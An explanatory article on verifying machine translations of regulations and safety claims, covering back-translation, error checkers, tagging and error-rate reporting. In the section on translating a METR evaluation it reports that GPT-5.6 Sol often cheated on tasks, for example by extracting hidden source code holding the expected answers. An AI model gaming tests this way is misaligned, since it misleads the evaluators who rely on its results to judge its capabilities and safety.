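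The best-known weakness of back-translation is that it can hide errors. In 2005 the linguist Harold Somers showed that a bad translation can come back as perfect English, with the idiom "tit for tat" as an example. Errors in numbers can disappear in the same way. Suppose that a model wrongly treats the Chinese unit yi (100 million) as a billion. It translates "350 billion" as 350 yi and then translates 350 yi back as "350 billion", so the English matches the original although the Chinese figure is only 35 billion. Similarly, if a system copies an English "1,500.5 kWh" unchanged into German, where it should be "1.500,5 kWh", the number will usually also return unchanged.

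Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, argue that round-trip translation works better with LLMs. Their benchmark, Lost in Translation, sends 200 English texts through eight chains of four languages, such as Japanese, Korean, Chinese and Russian, and then back into English. An LLM judge, Grok 4.1 Fast, compares the result with the original. It subtracts 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one, and a text needs a score of at least 80 to pass.

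Gemini 3 Flash passed on 97% of the texts when they were translated through chains of languages with plenty of training text. On two chains that included languages with little training text, such as Amharic and Guarani, it passed on 59%, and the next best model passed on 32%. A simpler test translates a text into one language and back. Its ranking of six versions of leading open models closely matched the ranking by users on the site LMArena (a correlation of 0.94).

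The pass mark is too lenient for a regulation. If the judge rates a wrong deadline as a major error, the text scores 95 and passes. It fails only if the judge rates the error as critical or finds several other errors. The main results also include no separate score for numbers.

Skorobogat and colleagues accept that errors in the intermediate languages can disappear, so they ran another test with 60 texts full of idioms, ambiguous words and difficult sentence structures. The ranking of the models stayed much the same. Reading the translations, they found that stronger models often carried an awkward phrase back into English instead of repairing it, apparently because the prompt told them to translate faithfully. This is good evidence that LLMs repair awkward wording less than older systems did, but the test did not cover figures. It also cannot rule out the error with yi, in which the model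 translates faithfully in both directions but gets the unit wrong.

### Operator manuals in 24 languages

*INVAR-Agri* (October 2026) compares back-translation with a trained checker and a rule check on the same errors. A manufacturer may publish a farm machine's manual in more than 20 languages but rarely has a reviewer for each language who also knows the machine. The paper's author, Timo Oksanen of the Technical University of Munich, wanted to find out whether software could help one expert who reads only English.

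The study uses 12 manuals from one manufacturer, ten for training and two for testing. Oksanen used software to plant 5,332 errors in the test manuals, each in a separate piece of text, and trained the same small model, EuroLLM with 1.7 billion parameters, for two jobs. As a back-translator, it turned each translation into English, and a program looked for the planted error in the result. As a checker, it received the English and the translation together and output either "Same meaning." or "Check:" with a description of the difference. The table gives the percentage of planted errors that each approach detected before and after training.

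| Planted error | Number | Back-translator, before | After | Checker, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number (30 hours becomes 300) | 1,094 | 97 | 93 | 26 | 85 |
| Unit (85 Nm becomes 85 N) | 383 | 100 | 88 | 15 | 62 |
| Opposite word ("off" becomes "on") | 1,098 | 70 | 60 | 17 | 93 |
| Weaker duty ("must" becomes "should") | 756 | 94 | 30 | 20 | 96 |
| Lost negation ("must not" becomes "may") | 988 | 85 | 66 | 28 | 98 |
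| Lost condition ("after cleaning" disappears) | 1,013 | unreliable | unreliable | 3 | 97 |

Training raised the back-translator's COMET score from 80.0 to 84.9 but made it worse at showing errors. In one case, the Estonian text said that used oil "should" be collected, but the trained model wrote "must be collected", as in the English manual. Oksanen gives two likely reasons. The model was trained on about 20 different translations of each English sentence, always with that sentence as the answer, so it learned to reproduce the sentence. Also, in 40% of the training pairs where the English had a word like "must", a faithful back-translation would not contain one, often because the other language uses an imperative, so the model learned to write "must" regardless of the translation. A manufacturer that trained a back-translator on its own manuals would get better quality scores but catch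 fewer errors.

Oksanen also read 117 back-translations without knowing which version of the model had produced them. When the planted error weakened a duty, it was visible in all nine back-translations from the untrained model and in none of the nine from the trained one. An automatic judge's verdicts matched Oksanen's in only 44% of these cases because it usually treated "must" and "should" as the same.

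The trained checker was good at detecting errors in words but unreliable with numbers. It was trained on numbers that had been doubled, halved or multiplied by 1.5, but tested on numbers that had been multiplied or divided by ten or had one digit changed. It found 86% to 95% of the numbers that had become ten times larger, depending on the training run, but only 4% to 55% of those that had become ten times smaller. It missed every case in which the unit of a tightening torque changed from Nm to N. Even when it correctly flagged a wrong unit, it quoted the right values in only 39% to 74% of cases, so a reviewer could not rely on its explanation.

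A rule check that compared numbers and units found all 1,477 planted number and unit errors. This was almost guaranteed, because the errors changed exactly what the program compared. The check also flagged 38% of Oksanen's 432 harmless edits, such as a different thousands separator or "N·m" for "Nm". It flagged all 111 changed thousands separators and all 47 changed unit spellings. These made up nearly all the false alarms, so two more rules would remove most of them.

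The rule check flagged 0.8% of the unmodified translations. The paper's results table gives 8.0%, but this must be a misprint, because the rule check and the checker together flagged only 4.0%. Together they found 97% of the planted errors other than lost conditions.

Oksanen also checked flags on real translations in Finnish, the only language besides English that the manual checks covered. The trained checker had found 91% of planted errors, but when it flagged 20 of 500 unmodified Finnish texts, only one flag pointed to a real difference, a missing "whenever possible". Ten flags came from "tulee", the usual Finnish word for an obligation, which the checker treated as "should". The other nine were for a missing negation where the Finnish expressed the same rule positively. Of 20 texts that the checker had not flagged, one contained an added word, and another was the wrong text because of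 a mistake in building the data.

The study covers one manufacturer and leaves out headings and tables, which contain many of a manual's numbers. It also assumes the English version is correct, so a dangerous instruction in the English would pass if it were translated faithfully.

### Why most flags are false

Most flags are false whenever errors are rare, even if the detector is good. Suppose that a document has 1,000 segments, 1% of them wrong, and that a detector catches 90% of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the correct segments. It catches 9 of the 10 errors and also flags 5% of the 990 correct segments, which is 49.5. Only 9 of its 58.5 flags, or about 15%, are real. In general,

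share of real flags = e × c / (e × c + (1 − e) × f)

where e is the share of segments with an error, c the share of errors that the detector catches and f the share of correct segments that it flags. The table applies the same detector to better and worse translations of the 1,000 segments.

| Segments with an error | Real flags | False flags | Share of real flags, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 45 | 67 |
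| 10 | 9 | 49.5 | 15 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 50 | 2 |

A better translation system therefore makes the same detector less useful. This also explains part of the gap between test scores and practice. On a balanced set like SynCED-EnDe, the detector in this example would have an MCC of 0.85. On the document with ten errors, its MCC would be 0.36, although it catches the same share of errors and raises false alarms at the same rate. Oksanen's Finnish result, one real error in every 20 flags, would be expected if about one text in 500 contained an error.

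The false-alarm rate matters more here than the share of errors caught. Catching all ten errors instead of nine would raise the share of flags that are real errors only from 15% to 17%, while cutting false alarms from 5% to 1% would raise it to 48%. For figures, a well-written rule check can already do better. If it flagged 0.8% of correct segments, as in Oksanen's test, and caught all ten errors, 56% of its flags would be real errors.

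Flagging a segment only when two detectors agree also reduces false alarms. If both worked as in the example and made their mistakes independently, about 8 correct flags and 2.5 false ones would remain, but the pair would miss two errors in ten. Real detectors' mistakes are unlikely to be independent, since two models trained on similar data may both misread a word like "tulee".

Even if only 15% of flagged segments contain errors, the flags save work. A reviewer would read about 59 segments instead of 1,000 and find nine of the ten errors. The tenth would be among the 940 or so unflagged segments. *INVAR-Agri* warns that reviewers may come to trust the "Same meaning." label and skim those segments. It also cites an experiment in which people relied too much on automatic feedback in 13.3% of cases when an LLM explained the errors, and in 7.2% when they saw a back-translation.

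## What a faithful translation of a safety-critical claim requires

To judge a flagged segment, a reviewer must know which parts of the source the translation has to preserve. A single claim can contain many such parts. For example, in a report published on 26 June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a 50% time horizon of "around 11.3hrs (95% CI: 5hrs - 40hrs)".

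METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the measure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software tasks and records how long they take, or uses estimates for some tasks. It then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance is 50%. It measures how hard a task the model can handle, in human working time. "CI" means confidence interval, the range of uncertainty around the estimate.

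GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR therefore calculated three results:

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual rule) | around 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Counted as success | beyond 270 hours | not given |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

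METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. In one sentence, the main claim is:

> In its report of 26 June 2026, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon at around 11.3 hours (95% CI: 5 to 40 hours), counting detected cheating as failure.

A careful German version might run:

> In seinem Bericht vom 26. Juni 2026 schätzte METR den 50-%-Zeithorizont von GPT-5.6 Sol auf rund 11,3 Stunden (95-%-Konfidenzintervall: 5 bis 40 Stunden) und wertete erkannte Betrugsversuche als Fehlschläge.

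Even the abbreviation needs care. German statisticians shorten "Konfidenzintervall" to KI, which is also the German abbreviation for artificial intelligence.

### What must not change

The table lists eleven features of a safety-critical claim, each with a fluent German wording that fails to preserve it. The unit example comes from an earlier METR report, on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which gives a time horizon "between 75m and 350m".

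| Feature | Original meaning | Faulty German | What the German means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 11.3 hours | 11 Stunden 30 Minuten | 11 hours 30 minutes |
| Unit | 75 to 350 minutes | 75 m bis 350 m | 75 to 350 metres |
| Comparator | Beyond 270 hours | bis zu 270 Stunden | Up to 270 hours |
| What the number measures | Difficulty of tasks | kann 11,3 Stunden selbstständig arbeiten | Can work alone for 11.3 hours |
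| Uncertainty range | The estimate could be 5 to 40 hours | bei Aufgaben von 5 bis 40 Stunden | For tasks of 5 to 40 hours |
| Condition | Cheating counts as failure | (left out) | One figure with no scoring rule |
| Comparison | Cheated more than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software | mehr als jedes andere Modell | More than any other model |
| Model and version | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5 | An earlier model |
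| Date | 26 June 2026 | derzeit | Currently |
| Source | METR | nach Angaben von OpenAI | According to OpenAI |
| Status | Estimated | METR wies nach | METR proved |

A program that compares numbers, names and identifiers would catch the wrong value, the shortened model name, the missing date and the wrong source, but it would probably miss the other seven errors.

A time horizon measures the length of tasks by how long they take people, but the term sounds like the length of time a model works, and this is the easiest mistake for a translator to make. In January, METR (2026) put it first in a list of common misreadings. Models usually finish the tasks they solve much faster than people do. The German word "Zeithorizont" normally means a planning period, so a literal translation needs a definition beside it. The translation also needs to state the kind of task. METR found time horizons 40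 to 100 times shorter for work that involves looking at a computer screen than for software tasks, so a translation that drops "software" makes the claim much broader.

Omitting an uncertainty range does more harm than slightly changing the estimate. Turning 11.3 hours into 11 hours 30 minutes adds only 12 minutes, which hardly matters when the range runs from 5 to 40 hours, but leaving out the range makes the estimate look precise. The January post gives Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of around 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Writing "4,49 Stunden" lowers the estimate by about 20 minutes, while omitting the interval hides that the post's author could not tell whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

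A translation can also make METR's estimate look like OpenAI's target. The German sentence "GPT-5.6 Sol soll einen Zeithorizont von 11,3 Stunden haben" can mean either that the model is said to have this time horizon or that it is supposed to have it. In the same report, METR says it believes the model does not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. "Critical" is the name of a level in that framework. The adjective "kritisch" would not show this, because German does not capitalise adjectives, so the translation should keep the English name in brackets.

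METR is an outside evaluator, but its independence was limited. It worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says it did not change its conclusions because of this review, and that readers should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A translation that keeps the figure but omits these disclosures makes METR look more independent than it was.

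Readers can tell from the date which measurement they have. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented newer evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which METR published on 20 November 2026. A December translation that calls the June estimate "current" would mislead readers even if every digit were right.

### A working procedure

The following steps cover all eleven features. Steps 1 to 5 are mostly work for software, and the last two need a person.

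1. **Start from the corrected text and record its date.** METR corrected a mistake in its calculations on 3 March 2026 that had affected published time horizons. METR (2026) explained it later that month as an error in regularisation, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from following the data too closely. Anyone translating from a February copy would spread the old figures. If the text contains raised digits, as in 10^25, they should go into caret notation before any software extracts the text.
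2. **List the protected items and decide how to handle each one.** "GPT-5.6 Sol" and "Time Horizon 1.1", the name of METR's test suite, need exact copying, including the point. The figure 11.3 needs conversion to 11,3. Agencies and laws need their established names from a glossary, and "time horizon" needs a definition. METR's own update log has both "GPT-5.1-Codex-Max" and "GPT-5.1 Codex Max", so the list should record the spelling used in each place.
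3. **Translate with the items marked.** The system should receive whole paragraphs, because the condition for a figure may stand in the previous sentence.
4. **Restore the copied items and recompute the converted ones.** If the converter cannot read a number, it should leave the text alone and flag it. In the English–German test by Kaye, an unreliable correction step gave worse results than no correction.
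5. **Check the result by program.** Besides comparing every item on the list with the source, the program should test whether the figures fit together. An estimate must lie between the ends of its interval. If a translator into English misreads the German "11.400" as 11.4, the interval around METR's 71 hours will run from 13 to 11.4, which a program can reject without knowing either language. The program also needs one fixed date convention for each source. Kaye's accepted both British and American readings, so it could not catch 3 April turning into 4 March.
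6. **Have a bilingual reader check what each number belongs to.** For every figure, the reader asks what it counts, for which model, under which condition and according to whom. A program would miss it if a translation swapped METR's 11.3 and 71 hours along with their intervals, just as it would miss the swapped reporting deadlines.
7. **Publish the original figure and name beside the translation.** A first mention could read "11,3 Stunden (im Original: 11.3hrs)", followed by the title, date and address of the report. Readers can then search for the source and correct an error that got through.

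*Benchmarking and Boosting Multilingual Capabilities of LVLMs via OCR-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar but shorter process for translating a set of test questions into several languages. An LLM translated each question three times, with instructions to leave numerals, variables and names unchanged. A second LLM chose the best version, and a native speaker checked it. For regulatory text, a program can also compare the three versions and send the reader any protected item on which they differ, since at least one version must be wrong. If all three make the same mistake, the comparison will miss it.

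### Locked placeholders or free translation

Step 3 does not specify how much of the text the system may access and change. Some translation software replaces protected strings with locked placeholders, which preserve the original characters as long as the placeholders remain intact. In free translation, the system receives the whole text and writes every character itself.

*Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed* (Graehl, 2026) reports the largest recent test of whether markers survive translation. Graehl, who works at the translation company RWS, needed training data for a program that finds personal information. Google's TranslateGemma translated texts containing numbered markers such as `GIVEN_NAME_1` into eight languages. A program checked that each marker's number appeared in the translation as often as expected, and a second model retried the translations that failed.

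| Stage | Texts | Accepted | Share accepted, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TranslateGemma 27B | 69,480 | 68,309 | 98.31 |
| Retry with Gemma 4 31B | 1,171 | 1,007 | 86.00 |
| Both stages | 69,480 | 69,316 | 99.76 |

The markers needed numbers because TranslateGemma sometimes translated their labels, returning a health marker in Turkish, for example, and the program used the number to restore the original label. More complicated markers did much worse. In a separate test that placed each marker next to the value it labelled, only 31 of 124 translations kept the format intact. Repairing the labels raised this to 50.

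These checks test only form, and Graehl notes that "structural recovery cannot certify meaning". In a small trial, a model that also had to replace each value with a local one kept every marker but twice put a city where a county belonged. The 99.76% figure measures how often the markers came back, and the share of correct translations could be lower.

Locking also ignores local conventions. In Graehl's earlier data, translated Korean sentences often kept the English order of given name and surname, and none used the usual Korean date format. A tagger trained on them mislabeled 65 of 79 Korean surnames as given names. Rewriting the dates in Korean style raised its score on Korean by 4.4 to 7.5 points. In a regulation, the same fault would produce dates that look foreign or that readers misinterpret.

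The form of the words around a number can also depend on the number. Polish has "1 godzina" (hour), "2 godziny", "5 godzin" and "11,3 godziny", so a system given only a marker in place of the number cannot determine which form is correct. Names can change form too, as when the German "Europäischer Rechnungshof" becomes "des Europäischen Rechnungshofs" in the genitive. A program that inserts the glossary form after "des" therefore makes an error.

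In *Towards Privacy-Preserving Machine Translation at the Inference Stage*, Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026) hid confidential details from an online translation service by replacing them with numbered tags. They translated the details separately, using a phrase table on the user's computer. They trained their translation models to handle the tags and used BLEU scores to measure the loss of translation quality.

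| What the tags replaced | General text, Chinese into English | Finance, Chinese into English | Finance, English into Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22.8 | 47.4 | 39.6 |
| People, places and organisations | 21.4 | 46.8 | 38.9 |
| The same, plus times and quantities | 20.8 | 45.9 | 37.8 |

Locking everything lowered BLEU by 1.5 to 2 points. Times and quantities, the items that matter most in a regulation, were the hardest to handle. The drop reflects both the loss of context around each tag and mistakes in the phrase table, some of which a converter written for numbers would avoid. BLEU also barely rises when locking saves a figure, so the comparison understates the benefit. The models were small and trained for this purpose, and current LLMs may cope better with missing context.

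Free translation, by contrast, can change names and codes that should be copied exactly. Wisniewski and colleagues found a Polish social media handle, @klimatyzacja ("air conditioning"), that became @airconditioning in a German sentence. Another system gave the code "tenotypic123CBSprk" a German ending, "tenotypisch123CBSprk". Both changes would be good translations of ordinary words. Some developers therefore tell an LLM to translate only the ordinary language and keep code, web addresses and symbols. *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation* (2025) calls this selective translation and gives the model a whole text at once to keep its sentences consistent. Such an instruction doesn't guarantee that the model will leave these items unchanged, as the altered links in the README files showed.

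A compromise is to put tags around an item but leave it visible, so that the system can choose the right noun or case and a program can find and check the item. Thennal, Biemann and Hatzel (2026), in *Just Use XML*, trained Meta's NLLB model on about 150,000 tagged sentences. On one test set, its average COMET score was 82.4, compared with 82.3 for the original model without tags. Researchers had long believed that such tags lowered translation quality.

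A broader test across 203 languages gives a less favourable picture. As the researchers inserted more complex combinations of tags, fewer of them survived.

| Tags in the sentence | Tags that survived, per cent | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None, original model | not applicable | 17.4 |
| Single | 92.5 | 17.6 |
| Simple combinations | 81.0 | 16.1 |
| Complex combinations | 69.3 | 15.5 |

The BLEU scores support the abstract's conclusion that tags do not compromise quality, but only for single tags. A sentence with a figure, a unit, a date and a cross-reference needs at least four tags. Tags also do not ensure that the words inside them are translated correctly. Thennal and colleagues checked 30 English–German examples by hand and found that 118 of 137 tagged items (86%) were correct.

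The prompt makes a large difference for general LLMs. Jon and Bojar (2026), in *CzechDocs*, translated formatted documents for foreigners living in Czechia and scored the translations with and without their tags. With a plain request to translate, OpenAI's small GPT-4.1 nano scored 25.4 with tags and 54.6 without. When the prompt also asked for the tags, the score with tags rose to 87.8, while the score without them hardly changed, at 55.4. Giving the model the rest of the document as context lowered the score with tags to 79.5.

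Jon and Bojar also removed the tags, translated the plain text and put the tags back by matching words in the two languages. This gave the best score with tags, 89.0, but the text score fell from 55.7 to 50.4. The model and the prompt were the same, so putting the tags back seems to have damaged the text. Tags in running text are also easier to handle than tags in documents with a complex structure. In *Structured Document Translation via Format Reinforcement Learning* (2025), special training improved the match between source and translated tags by 10.9 points over prompting on complex documents, but by only 4.7 points on text with simple tags. Tables, which hold many of the figures, may therefore need separate handling.

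These results support a mixed approach for regulatory text. Serial numbers, web addresses and model names can be replaced with numbered placeholders, since their characters have little effect on grammar. Quantities, dates and names of institutions should stay visible inside simple tags, and a program should then compare each number with the source or recompute it. If a placeholder or tag disappears, a second model can retry the segment, as in Graehl's test, and a human translator can take over if the retry fails. None of these experiments tested the combination on regulations, so its error rate is unknown.

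### What translation standards demand

The main international standards set requirements for the translation process and the people who carry it out. ISO 17100:2015 requires a second qualified person to compare the finished translation with the source, but it does not cover machine translation that a person then edits. ISO 18587:2017 sets requirements for full post-editing, in which a person corrects the machine's output until it is comparable to a human translation, and for post-editors' skills.

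Neither standard sets a maximum number of wrong figures, and a company can follow either one without knowing how often its translations change a threshold. ISO 17100 requires a comparison similar to step 6, but a reviser who reads for general accuracy may overlook the link between a figure and its condition. A list of protected items would give the reviser specific things to check.

Organizations that translate policy documents for information have an easier task than the EU's lawyer-linguists, because their translations have no legal force. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which translates Chinese documents on AI into English, usually puts the source, a link to the Chinese text and the translation date at the top. For amounts in yuan, it usually adds a dated exchange rate. The translation keeps the original amount, and readers can convert it themselves.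 This is a low-effort form of step 7.

An organisation may be unable to pay for a full check of every item. Radunovic points out that the risk of a wrong translation has to be weighed against the risk of providing none. A pension fund that cannot afford seven bilingual reviewers could check only the amounts, deadlines and required actions, and print the Dutch original beside the rest. The full check is easier to justify for a legal threshold or a claim about a model's safety, because other people will quote the figure.

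### Reporting the results

Most of the published tests report an average score or a pass rate, and neither tells a regulator how many documents are safe to use. Radunovic gives the reason: one bad paragraph can invalidate a document with a good average. Two measures together would be more useful:

errors per thousand = 1000 × (protected items translated wrongly / protected items in the source)

clean documents = documents with no wrong item / all documents

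The list of protected items comes from the source, so a missing item counts as an error. A figure with the right digits but the wrong condition is also an error. Items that the translation adds are not on the list, so testers should count them separately and should not count a document that contains one as clean.

An invented result for 50 documents with 10,000 protected items might look like this:

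| Type of item | Items | Wrong | Errors per thousand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values and units | 4,000 | 4 | 1.0 |
| Comparators and conditions | 800 | 8 | 10.0 |
| Dates | 1,500 | 3 | 2.0 |
| Names | 1,700 | 17 | 10.0 |
| Identifiers and references | 2,000 | 2 | 1.0 |
| All | 10,000 | 34 | 3.4 |

Suppose that 31 of the 50 documents (62%) have no errors. More than a third of the documents then contain an error, even though the overall rate of 3.4 looks low. The rates by type show where to focus. Here a better glossary would remove more errors than a better number converter, and a human needs to check the comparators.

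If 50 translated documents in a row contain no errors, the share of documents with errors could still be as high as 5.8%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the share is at most 1% would take about 300 error-free documents in a row.

Testers also have to publish their scoring rules, because results can depend on them. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 11.3 hours to more than 270 when cheating counted as success. In translation, if one item in a hundred had a valid but unusual thousands separator and testers counted it as wrong, the rate in the example would rise from 3.4 to 13.4.

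Evaluators should measure the error rate twice, once on the system's raw output and once after the human check. The first rate allows comparisons between systems, and the second describes what readers receive. For the second rate, another bilingual reader who has not seen the corrections should check a sample. Both rates should come with a list of all the errors found, since 11 hours 30 minutes and "up to 270 hours" each count as one error.
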